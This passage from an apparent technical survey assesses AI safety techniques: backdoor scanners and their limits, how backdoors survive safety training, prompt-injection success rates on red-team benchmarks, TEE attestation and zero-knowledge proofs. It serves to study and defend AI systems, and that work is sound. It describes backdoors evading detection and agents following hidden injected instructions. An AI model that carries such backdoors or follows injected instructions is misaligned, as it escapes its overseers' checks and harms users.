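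False alarms are also hard to predict, because a rate measured with one way of training may not hold for another. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) raised no false alarms in earlier tests, but then flagged two out of two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can enter it and check the model's output. A clean scan is not strong evidence that a network has no backdoor, since theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov's team rule out any reliable scanner for certain networks. Kaneko's result is more hopeful, but it covers only backdoors planted through poisoned labels and requires the defender to have examples of the trigger.

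### Safety training, and whether red-teaming is quantifiable

In safety training, developers fine-tune a model on examples and ratings of good answers so that it refuses harmful requests. Red teams then try to provoke the behaviour that the training was meant to prevent, and developers often train the model on the failures.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel's team cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that after a model's release, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its guardrails.

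The best argument for calling red-teaming quantifiable is that it produces rates developers can compare and try to reduce. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, none of 949 injected attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. This puts the success rate for attacks drawn in the same way below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. A buyer choosing between two models would reasonably want to know such a figure.

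But attackers choose their own methods, and the measured success rate depends heavily on which ones the testers tried. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), one competition with 272,000 prompt injections recorded success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% on 13 leading models, while another benchmark recorded 13% to 43% on six. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 99.3%.

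The verdict is therefore "no". The measured rate would be a bound only if attackers drew their prompts at random from the testers' pool, and few serious attackers would do that.

### Is a TEE verifiable if its maker must be trusted?

A TEE provides an exact, signed claim that a program with a particular hash ran on a genuine chip, and anyone can check the signature. It may seem unfair to mark down TEEs for relying on a chip maker, since many zero-knowledge proofs depend on elliptic curves, which now look less secure.

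The two kinds of assumption differ in who can test them. Any mathematician can look for a weakness in a published mathematical problem, but a customer can't inspect the factory that put a secret key into a chip. The TEE.fail attack showed that outsiders can extract such keys. *Can Open Be Too Open?* similarly objects that attested training "only shifts the trust". Attested training has so far proved workable only for small models and fine-tuning.

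A trusted execution environment (TEE) is best described as partly verifiable. Anyone can verify that a key signed the hash, but the signature does not prove that the chip ran the program. This also limits the TEE's auditability, because the auditor relies on the same key.

### Which properties come together

Every technique marked "yes" for quantifiability is also marked "yes" for verifiability, because a number can bound the success of previously unseen attackers only if someone has proved the bound. Some techniques are verifiable but not quantifiable, because a proof can show that an agent follows a rule without measuring how much harm the rule still allows.

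Private training is composable because privacy losses add up. Re-execution, TEEs and signed provenance are composable because the hash of each stage's output must match that of the next stage's input. These three techniques establish where a model came from, but they do not limit the harm it can do.

Auditability is the rarest property. Only zero-knowledge proofs and bound propagation are rated "yes", because their proofs cover a particular run or set of weights, whereas the theorem behind private training applies only to the training method.

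Only zero-knowledge proofs have all four properties. They can't cover data collection, because they can't establish that the people who wrote the data were honest. They also can't yet cover the training of large language models, because proving it is too slow.

Conversion is the easiest stage to cover. If a developer publishes the original weights, the quantised weights and a deterministic rounding program, re-execution has all four properties too. During serving, a zero-knowledge proof can establish which model produced an answer, but no technique with all four properties stops an agent from following a hidden instruction.
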